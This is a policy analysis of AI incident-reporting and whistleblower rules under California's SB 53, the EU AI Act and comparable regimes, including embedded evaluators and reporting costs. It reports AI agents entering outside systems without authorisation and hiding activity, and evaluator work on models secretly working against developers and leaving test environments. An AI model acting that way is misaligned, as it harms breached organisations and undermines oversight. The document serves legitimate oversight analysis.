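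Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to raise a concern. They must share the disclosures and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with any officer or director the disclosure accuses.

If an employee sues over a dismissal, for example, and shows that retaliation for a protected disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also order temporary relief during the case. These rules probably deter companies more than the fine, which is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 per cent of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large".

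The Institute for Law & AI finds several gaps:

- **People.** Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, although developers often hire them to test for dangerous behaviour. It is also unclear which employees are "covered". A broad reading would include anyone with some responsibility for information security, and a narrow one only part of the safety team.
- **Risks.** An employee who expects 49 deaths falls just short of SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to one person. A cyberattack that a human directs the model to carry out doesn't count at any scale.
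- **Recipients.** The law does not expressly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency. It also leaves Cal OES off the list of recipients for reports about catastrophic risk, although employees can report violations of law there.
- **Anonymity.** SB 53 does not require the Attorney General or Cal OES to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, and it does not expressly forbid a company to look for the author of an anonymous internal report. An employee can use the internal channel in good faith, but has no claim under this section if the company identifies and punishes them and a court finds that their belief lacked reasonable cause.

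In the invented break-in of 2 March, SB 53 probably doesn't require a report if the agent hid nothing, so an engineer who called the Attorney General couldn't point to a missed deadline. To be protected, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the break-in revealed a catastrophic risk, or that the company had violated its own safety framework, perhaps by skipping log reviews it had promised. Her protection is weakest for borderline events that the company also doesn't have to report.

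Talking to an outside evaluator is riskier still, because SB 53 does not list evaluators among the people to whom an employee may safely disclose a danger. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

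### The EU's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened its own whistleblower channel in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the channel's intended users, a much wider group than California's covered employees. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names.

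At first, the tool offered confidentiality but no automatic protection against retaliation. Protection began on 2 August 2026, when the EU's Whistleblower Directive began to cover breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco could also use the tool, but might find it hard to enforce the directive's protection against an American employer.

The EU protects more people than California does, but its protection is less clear for reports of dangers that break no rule. The Directive applies to reports of infringements, so an employee worried about a near miss would have to connect it to a duty in the Act, such as the duty to reduce systemic risks. A covered employee in California can report a sufficiently large danger even if the company has broken no law.

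The tool's timetable is also slow for an emergency. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether it can handle the case, and describes any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, though officials can act sooner. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the company's own report could be due before a whistleblower receives an acknowledgement.

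### From a scientific-panel alert to a demand for information

The AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts can turn outside evidence into a formal warning. The procedure combines the European Commission's *Article 90*, on alerts, with the European Commission's *Article 91*, on information requests:

1. Panel members suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. If they need more evidence, they can ask the Commission to demand it from the developer. They must justify the request, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's work.
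2. At least a simple majority of the panel's members votes for an alert, as Springflod's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* sets out.
3. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, with its reasons, the relevant facts and a point of contact at the developer.
4. The AI Office informs the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may then use its powers, but doesn't have to.
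5. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The Commission can then send a formal request that states its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
6. The developer must answer. Its lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

If the answers to an information request are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model after consulting the Board. Under *Article 92*, the European Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. After an alert about a concrete risk, the office may start an evaluation without first showing that an information request failed.

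Officials must know something before they can demand more, and the panel's right to ask for evidence partly solves this problem. For example, experts who read the volunteers' findings about the German wiki could have asked the Commission to obtain OpenAI's logs. But they would first have had to identify OpenAI, because both the information request and the alert must name a developer.

Neither article sets a deadline for the panel's vote or the Commission's response, and the Commission chooses the developer's deadline case by case. That makes the procedure better suited to a continuing danger than to an attack in progress. The Commission can also send requests without an alert, as it probably did in August 2026.

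### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. By late November both companies had signed up evaluators, but on very different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They can't see customer data or privileged legal exchanges, and they generally need internal approval to see model architecture. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can redact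 passages only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

Anthropic's other main evaluator, Accenture, is less independent because Anthropic pays it directly and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

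OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

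*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI may also ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

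NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), in Mother Jones, made a similar criticism, though Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Mowshowitz was glad to see the programme and thought the evaluators credible, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

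OpenAI's limits on conversations matter most for informants. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's advance approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR text republished by HeadTopics. An employee therefore can't report a concern to Apollo confidentially.

The public record does not settle whether embedded evaluators may tell a government what they find. The known terms mostly concern publication, and Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic acknowledged that standards for evaluators' reporting were still open. Officials can read a published report, but a danger that Apollo found in its second week might not be published for months. OpenAI's rules also include "responsible disclosure periods", a term that usually means time for a company to fix a flaw before others hear of it.

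The law does little to fill this gap. An evaluator could report an incident to Cal OES as a member of the public, but this might breach a confidentiality agreement, and SB 53 would not protect the evaluator's access or contract. The EU's tool is probably open to embedded evaluators, since they are professionally connected to the developer. A clause in each agreement could solve this by allowing the evaluator to notify a named authority of a serious incident immediately, whatever the publication timetable.

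### Who sees a report after it arrives

| Information | First recipient | Who else may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| California incident report | Cal OES | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies |
| California covered employee's report | Attorney General, among others | Same |
| California internal-use summary | Cal OES | Staff with a specific need to know; no express route to other agencies |
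| New York incident report or internal-use summary | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Other government bodies |
| Confidential information under the EU AI Act | Commission or national authority | Other EU authorities; foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement |

California's officials may pass on incident and whistleblower reports but don't have to. Before passing one on, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. These reports, like the internal-use summaries, are exempt from the state's public records law.

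Arnold and Llerena object most strongly to limits on sharing internal-use assessments, and give the example of a report kept within a state agency in Illinois. These assessments may contain the first signs of a national security danger, which a state emergency office has neither the expertise nor the authority to handle.

The public will see only anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The office's first annual summary is due to the Legislature and the Governor on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. An incident that the office reviews just after one summary will not appear until the next one, about a year later. With so few frontier developers, the office may also have to leave out useful details to keep readers from guessing which company was involved.

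*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law) requires the Attorney General to produce a separate summary of covered employees' reports on the same schedule. The summary excludes reports from other employees under the general whistleblower law, so a low total wouldn't mean that few people had complained.

Under Article 78(5) of the AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*), the Commission and member states may, where necessary, exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries if they have concluded an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena want the United States and its allies to use this route. But the article refers to "regulatory authorities", and the British and American AI institutes mainly test and advise. An arrangement would have to establish whether they qualify, and whether a state office such as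 Cal OES does.

Secrecy has benefits because a report may describe a flaw that other attackers could use or reveal how a developer trains its models. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If five agencies each had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. Companies that expect leaks may also stop volunteering information.

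But if an authority withholds everything, the one office able to help may not learn of the incident. If the Commission learned that an agent had found a way into a common type of server, a foreign cybersecurity agency could warn the owners of similar servers without knowing the developer's name or seeing its logs. Authorities could immediately share the date, the technique and the kind of system affected, and keep the full report for those who need it to investigate.

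The case for secrecy is strongest for a whistleblower's identity, because other agencies rarely need it to protect anyone. But removing the name may not be enough. If only five people had access to a log, the company could work out who had spoken from a precise account of its contents.

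## Timely reports and the burden on developers

Even with help from outsiders, authorities depend mainly on developers' own reports. Reporting takes staff time and can expose a company to lawsuits. Companies in other industries raise both points when governments propose short deadlines or broad definitions. The burden has several parts, and a rule can increase one of them while barely changing the others.

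### Where the costs arise

Detecting incidents can cost far more than reporting them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began reviewing its agents' past actions. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told The Straits Times that the company was sifting through 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine. The review costs more than US$500,000 a day, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). At that rate, 100 days of review would cost more than US$50 million. OpenAI has said that the work will take months, and it has already notified more than 100 organisations, as The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports.

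Only part of this work is due to reporting. Even without reporting to any government, OpenAI would have to do much of the same search to find the systems its agents had entered and to fix its own controls. The review is also large because OpenAI is looking for events its monitoring missed months earlier.

Once staff find an event, they have to judge whether it is reportable. A vague definition makes that judgment slower and easier to contest. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They describe how unclear rules on vehicle defects allowed carmakers to deny that a defect existed or that it affected safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

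Writing the report can take engineers away from containment, the work of stopping an incident and limiting the damage, because both jobs may need the few who understand the attack. A report that takes 200 hours of work and is due within 72 hours would occupy nearly seven people working ten-hour days. With a 15-day deadline, two or three people could write it during normal working hours.

A report can also create legal exposure, because a regulator or an injured company may use it as evidence. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes how California's investigation of OpenAI advanced while the company was disclosing more activity by its agents. The Hugging Face attack prompted the investigation in September, not the later notices, but a company in OpenAI's position could reasonably expect each new notice to bring more questions.

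Finally, the authority has to read the reports, discard the trivial ones, connect those that describe the same problem and ask for missing facts.

### Thresholds, deadlines and detail

Legislators can ask for more in three ways: they can lower the threshold for a reportable event, shorten the deadline, or require more detail.

| Cost | Lower threshold | Shorter deadline | More detail |
|---|---|---|---|
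| Detecting events | Rises, because milder events count | Little change if the clock starts at discovery | Rises if the company must keep more logs |
| Judging events | More events to judge, but a simple test can make each one easier | Less time, so companies report more doubtful cases | Little change |
| Writing reports | More reports | The same work in fewer days, plus later corrections | Longer reports |
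| Lost time for containment | Small if the deadline is generous | Rises most | Rises if the detail is due early |
| Legal exposure | More events on record | More early statements that turn out wrong | More evidence in each report |
| The authority's sorting | More reports | More incomplete reports | More to read, but fewer questions to ask |

A lower reporting threshold can make it easier to decide what to report. SB 53's deception category requires a company to decide whether an event showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which could take lawyers and engineers weeks. If the law covered any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, the company would send more reports, but staff could often decide in minutes whether an event qualified.

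Reporting takes the most time away from containing an incident when developers must file a detailed report on a short deadline. It takes little time away when a short deadline applies only to a few basic facts, or when developers have longer to write a detailed report.

### A short notice first and a full report later

The reporting burden depends heavily on how much detail officials require. Suppose a developer has 80 reportable incidents in a year, and an initial notice takes four hours to write while a full report takes 200. If the developer sends notices for all 80 and officials request full reports on the eight most serious, the total is 1,920 hours.

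| System | Calculation | Developer's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 80 × 4 | 320 |
| Notice for all, full report for eight | 320 + 8 × 200 | 1,920 |
| Full report for all | 80 × 200 | 16,000 |

More generally, let *N* be the number of incidents, *a* the hours for a notice, *b* the hours for a full report and *s* the share of incidents that need one:

total hours = *N*(*a* + *sb*)

Two-stage reporting takes less time than full reports alone as long as *s* is below 1 − *a*/*b*, or 98 per cent here. Officials could ask for full reports on up to 78 of the 80 incidents and still save developers time.

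The authority also saves time. If a specialist needs one hour to read a notice and 20 to read a full report, reading 80 full reports would take 1,600 hours, compared with 240 under the two-stage system.

Two-stage reporting could also settle a disagreement among governments. Lehane said some want OpenAI to do "a really deep analysis" before it contacts them, while others "just want to know as soon as we know". K. Shanmugam, a minister in Singapore, had asked two days earlier for immediate details so that governments could follow incidents in real time. With two reports, a government can have both the early warning and the analysis, and officials who don't want preliminary findings can wait for the second.

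Lehane said that OpenAI contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is "confident" it has identified an incident, but he did not commit to a deadline. A case in New South Wales suggests that OpenAI can confirm an incident quickly. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI discovered on 29 September that its agents had entered a state government website in June and obtained non-public historical bushfire data. It told the state government and Australia's cyber intelligence agency after a 48-hour review. In the Medicare case, it had waited about a month after discovery.

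As with Medicare, most of the delay came before discovery, which was at least 91 days after the New South Wales breach.

Another problem with two-stage reporting is that officials have to choose which incidents deserve a full report from notices that may omit the most important facts. They could reduce this risk by also requesting full reports on a few incidents chosen at random. Five extra reports would add 1,000 hours in the example, but developers could no longer assume that a bland notice would prevent a request for a full report.

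The example also leaves out the work of finding and judging incidents. If staff examined ten events for each one they reported, at three hours per event, they would spend 2,400 hours, more than on all the writing in the two-stage system. At $150 an hour, even the 16,000 hours of full reports would cost $2.4 million, less than five days of OpenAI's review at its reported daily cost.

### Data protection and securities rules

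The best-known short deadline is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. An organisation that becomes aware of a personal data breach must notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours. If it takes longer, it must explain why. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

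The GDPR lets organisations report a data breach in phases, sending the first facts within 72 hours and the rest later. They must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those they don't report, and the authority can inspect it. A similar record-keeping rule for AI would let officials check how a developer classified its near misses without requiring an immediate report on each one.

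Some organisations over-reported data breaches when the GDPR first took effect. James Dipple-Johnstone, then a deputy commissioner at Britain's data protection regulator, said in September 2018 that its breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to an officer that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. Companies may have been unusually cautious because the law was new and carried large fines. The figure also doesn't measure how many organisations reported late or not at all.

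In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to relax the rule, although reporting in phases already eased the pressure of the 72-hour deadline. Under the proposal, organisations would have 96 hours and would notify the authority only of breaches likely to pose a high risk to people.

Under American securities law, by contrast, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, as CNA explains. The disclosure covers the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company. If some facts are unavailable at first, the company can add them in an amended filing.

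The four days start when the company judges an incident to be material, so the public may learn of it long after the company discovers it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to make this judgement "without unreasonable delay", but sets no fixed time limit. The rule also protects investors rather than the people an incident harms. An AI agent could seriously damage a small charity without materially affecting a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

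Companies over-reported here as well. In May 2024, Erik Gerding, who led the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to stop using the mandatory section of the form for incidents they had not found to be material. He suggested using another section for voluntary disclosures, because investors might otherwise mistake a minor incident for a material one. An AI regulator could avoid similar confusion by providing separate forms for mandatory and precautionary reports.

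### The American cyber rule for critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA, will require many American organisations to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The law covers 16 sectors, including energy, healthcare and information technology.

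CISA's cost estimate for the proposed rule is the most detailed official figure among these comparisons. Industrial Cyber's *CISA proposes cyber incident reporting rules under CIRCIA to strengthen US cybersecurity* gives a total of $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion. The rule could affect 316,244 organisations, which would send 210,525 reports. According to Utility Dive, the estimate covers 11 years and counts follow-up reports and repeated reports from the same organisation.

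| Average over 11 years | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reports per day | 52 |
| Industry's cost per covered organisation | About $400 a year |
| Industry's cost per report | About $6,650 |
| Government's cost per report | About $5,700 |

The government would spend about 86 cents for every dollar that industry spends, so legislators who count only the developer's paperwork could miss almost half the cost. The average cost per report overstates the cost of writing one, because CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) also counts the time organisations spend learning the rule and the cost of preserving records.

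*CIRCIA* (Jaikaran, 2024), from the Congressional Research Service, compares the rule's total cost with estimated cybercrime losses of more than $450 billion in the United States in 2024 alone. The rule would cost about $240 million a year, so it would pay for itself if it prevented about 0.05 per cent of those losses. That is a small share, but nobody has yet shown that the reports would prevent that much.

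Industry objects to more than the cost of reporting. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026), written by lawyers at a firm that advises companies on cybersecurity, summarises the meetings CISA held in June. Several participants warned that CISA would be flooded with reports of little value, because the definition of a reportable incident covers serious incidents even in systems that are not critical. Others objected to the amount of information due within 72 hours. Some feared that a central collection of reports would show attackers how companies' systems work and which weaknesses remain unfixed.

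CISA answered the objection about time by noting that organisations can file supplemental reports to add or correct facts after the first report. This two-stage reporting helps only if the first form is short. CISA also asked critics for specific wording and objective criteria instead of general requests to narrow the rule. The warning about a flood of reports is still a prediction, since the mandatory rule is not yet in force.

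Congress required CISA to issue a final rule within 18 months of the proposal, which CISA published in April 2024. CISA sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, about a year after the deadline, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) projects that the rule will take effect in early 2027. Its final scope and costs may differ from those in the proposal.

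In November, CISA released a more detailed form for the reports it already receives. The form uses standard terms for attackers' techniques, which helps analysts recognise related attacks. Well-chosen questions can therefore reduce the authority's work even though they lengthen the form.

### What companies leave out

A rule can produce too many trivial reports and still miss important ones. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's study of American data breach laws, which found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average when companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general. The duty may have deterred unsafe practices. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves also took the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

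Complaints are an indirect measure, and other changes in those states might explain part of the fall. But the loophole is a useful warning for AI law. The dispute over whether the EU AI Act covers models in testing raises a similar risk.

Under-reporting is hard to measure without a second source. Researchers estimated that official systems in American aviation captured 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came from one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Reports from air traffic staff made up 7 per cent of the database. An AI authority could compare developers' reports with those from victims and cloud companies. If victims often reported break-ins that developers had not, the authority would know that it was missing incidents.

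### Wider triggers and periodic reports

Arnold and Llerena would combine their wider reporting trigger and slower deadlines with lighter paperwork. Most events would require only a brief report, while those in today's narrow categories would require more demanding disclosures. Developers would have to report stolen model weights even if nobody had yet been harmed.

They also propose letting regulators revise the list of reportable events. Behaviour that is alarming when a model first shows it may become routine once people understand it. Officials could then stop asking for individual reports on it without waiting for new legislation.

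The main difficulty is their criterion that information be "unexpected". A developer that has seen ten similar break-ins could say that it expected the eleventh. Wei and Heim list several alternatives, such as a list of reportable events or thresholds based on a system's behaviour, but leave open which would suit AI. A list is easier to apply, while a general category covers events that nobody thought to list. Regulators could use a list for urgent notices and the general category for slower reports.

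Reporting near misses adds to the burden. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused none. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. If all 80 incidents in the earlier example had caused harm, there could be up to 24,000 near misses at that ratio. Reporting them would take up to 96,000 hours, even at only four hours per notice. Nobody has established a comparable ratio for AI, and automated tests might produce a much higher or lower one.

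Developers could instead report near misses in batches. A quarterly report might state how many times agents tried to leave a test environment, how many succeeded, which safeguards stopped the others and how these numbers had changed. Officials would lose some detail about individual events but could see a trend they might miss in thousands of separate notices.

Arnold and Llerena find periodic reports increasingly attractive for models that stay inside a company, which have no release date to prompt a report. They cite METR's argument that regular reports save time and reduce the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release. But periodic reports are too slow for an attack in progress, so a developer would still need to send an immediate notice of any event that threatened people or systems outside the company.

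Periodic reports also need minimum standards. If a law requires companies to report the results of risk assessments but doesn't say what an assessment must include, a company can reduce its reporting by assessing less. Kolt and colleagues raise a similar concern that some developers might run safety tests less rigorously if they had to disclose every result. Requiring a minimum set of tests would limit this, but companies might still avoid optional tests that could produce bad news.

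### Separating reports from punishment

Companies may report more if the law limits how others can use what they report. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions, such as reporting promptly and honestly. Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours for AI developers, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. They also propose penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

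CIRCIA includes protections of this kind. Fein and colleagues list an exemption from public records requests, a provision that reporting does not waive legal privilege, and a ban on regulatory enforcement based on a report's contents.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because a hospital that reports a cyberattack under CIRCIA is usually the victim, whereas a developer may have to report that its own agent attacked a hospital. Broad immunity would be much harder to defend for the developer. Legislators could protect the notice itself but still allow penalties based on logs or other evidence that officials obtained independently. The hospital that was attacked should also remain free to seek compensation.

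The strongest evidence for separating reports from punishment comes from aviation. Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it instead of the Federal Aviation Administration, the industry's regulator. NASA removes the reporters' identities, and the regulator generally cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports, according to Wei and Heim, and has revealed hazards that other sources missed.

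A similar system for American railways, also run by NASA, did much worse. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Protection alone was evidently not enough to persuade most companies to join. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete intensely and there are almost no labour unions to help run such programmes. An AI regulator that copied the aviation regulator's close relationship with industry could also grow too dependent on the companies it supervised.

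Fear of litigation affects what companies record as well as what they report. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that firms may keep fewer records if they expect opponents to use them in court. A developer that kept fewer records would spend less on reporting, but its next incident would be harder to investigate.

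Anonymity is a weaker protection for developers than for pilots. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that the government can learn without punishing those who look for problems. But the details of an incident may identify the company, and officials can't ask an unknown company to stop an attack. Kolt and colleagues would therefore give trusted government bodies the company's name but remove it from the versions sent to other developers and outside experts.

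Wei and Heim conclude that systems designed both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible are rare, because the two goals often require opposite designs. A government could run a mandatory channel for serious incidents, where reports can lead to penalties, and a voluntary channel for near misses, where they normally can't. It would need a rule for events that fit both. Otherwise a developer could report a serious break-in through the voluntary channel and claim its protection.

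### Smaller firms and differing forms

Reporting takes a larger share of a small firm's resources than of a large firm's. If an employee works about 1,700 hours a year, a 200-hour report takes 1.2 per cent of a ten-person company's annual working time, but only 0.002 per cent of a 5,000-person company's. A small firm may also have no in-house lawyer to judge whether an event must be reported.

The proposed CIRCIA rule generally exempts small businesses but covers those that meet certain criteria for their sector. Many participants in CISA's meetings wanted the agency to stop covering larger companies because of their size and rely only on the sector criteria. A large company that does nothing critical would then not have to report.

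A developer's size is an imperfect guide to the danger its AI poses. A small company can run an agent that breaks into a hospital's computer systems, and it may have weaker monitoring than a large developer. It would make more sense to exempt small firms from long reports than from the four-hour notice. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a well-funded authority could help developers prepare their disclosures, which would benefit small firms most.

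Firms of every size face overlapping rules. Wei and Heim report that 22 US federal agencies had at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, some of them duplicates. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, one attack on a publicly traded defence contractor could require a report to the military within 72 hours and a filing with the SEC within four business days of the company deciding that the attack is material. CIRCIA could add a third report.

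CIRCIA partly addresses duplicate reporting by exempting an organisation from reporting to CISA if it has to send substantially similar information to another federal agency on a similar timetable and the two agencies have agreed to share it. But the proposed rule did not name any existing requirement that would qualify. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, has since said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

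AI developers face the same problem across borders. Suppose each of the 80 incidents requires a notice in four jurisdictions. If each jurisdiction has its own form and each form takes four hours, the developer would spend 1,280 hours on all the incidents. If the developer could write one common notice per incident in four hours and spend half an hour adapting it for each additional jurisdiction, the total would be 440 hours.

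Different reporting forms burden developers less than different safety standards do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes an argument that companies can cheaply supply different documents in different countries, because the expensive part, the model, stays the same. But even with a common form, companies would have to make separate legal judgements wherever definitions differ. California's categories of critical safety incident, for example, have no direct equivalent in EU law.

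Governments could still agree on a few basic fields, such as the dates of the event and its discovery, the model, the systems affected and whether the danger continues. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a single contact point for reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and it forwards each report to the agencies responsible. A similar centre for AI could send one notice to several authorities, and each could then ask only for the extra facts its own law requires.

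## How developers can time releases and disclosures

Shared forms would make reports easier to write, but developers would still influence when they have to report. A developer can release a model just before a new rule applies, call the release a preview, announce bad news on a busy day, or leave its logs unread. The same timing can have innocent reasons, so a suspicious date alone is weak evidence of evasion.

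### Releasing before a legal cutoff

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but Article 111(3) gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they had already placed on the EU market. EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that legislators kept this wording when they amended the Act in 2026. In *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons considers the exemption sensible because companies need significant time and effort to comply.

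A company that released a model on 1 August 2025 therefore had two years to comply, while one that released it a day later had none. The practical advantage was smaller because, according to the European Commission, its power to fine developers began only on 2 August 2026, so the earlier release avoided one year of possible fines. A frontier developer may also replace a model long before the two years are over.

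The exemption is worth more if the developer can keep improving the old model without losing it. The Commission's guidelines focus on the large pre-training run, in which a model acquires its general abilities. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) interprets them to mean that later development by the original developer never creates a new model. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) more cautiously says the guidelines support an argument that an updated model keeps its exemption unless the developer carries out a new large pre-training run. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree with them.

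OpenAI passed up this advantage with GPT-5. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) notes that OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025, five days after the cutoff. If avoiding the rules had been a high priority, OpenAI could have tried to launch it six days earlier. But one release can't show how developers behave in general, and OpenAI may have felt little urgency to avoid the rules because fines were still a year away.

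OpenAI's training-data summaries fit that explanation. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of a model's training data by the time they place the model on the EU market. In December 2025, Open Future found no meaningful summaries for the new models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) lists 11 December 2025 as the model's market date and says the summary was last updated on 30 July 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026.

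Both documents are marked as first versions. If they were published on the dates they carry, OpenAI published the GPT-5.2 summary 231 days late and three days before the Commission could start fining the company. Companies may therefore respond more to the date penalties begin than to the date a duty begins. However, OpenAI could also have prepared the summaries as a batch, and two documents from one company are weak evidence.

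Legislators could prevent a rush to release models before a rule takes effect by exempting only models released before they announced it. Developers would then have no time to react, but those who released a model between the announcement and the start date would have less time to comply. Alternatively, legislators could end the exemption when a model changes significantly, as the AI Act already does for older high-risk systems whose designs change significantly.

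### How to test for a rush of releases

An analyst can look for a rush by comparing the number of releases in the weeks before a cutoff with the number in a normal period. The analyst also needs a control group of similar models that the rule doesn't cover, because a major conference or a competitor's launch could increase releases of all models. For the EU cutoff, this group could include models that developers don't sell in Europe.

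Suppose that an analyst counts releases in the four weeks on either side of a cutoff.

| | Normal four weeks | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Control group | 8 | 10 | 8 |

Releases in the control group rose by a quarter before the cutoff, so the analyst would have expected five covered releases even without a rush:

extra releases = 9 − 4 × (10 / 8) = 4

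After the cutoff, the control group was back to normal, but there were three fewer covered releases than usual. Developers had probably moved up about three releases to before the cutoff. If the number of covered releases had stayed normal afterwards, the extra releases would more likely have come from a general increase in activity.

This test is weak when there are few releases. If releases follow a Poisson process with an average of four per period, chance alone will produce eight or more about 5 per cent of the time, and nine or more about 2 per cent. Releases would therefore have to at least double before the count looked unusual. Clifford Chance notes that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice was drafted on the assumption that only about five to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk. A real but modest rush among so few companies could easily go unnoticed.

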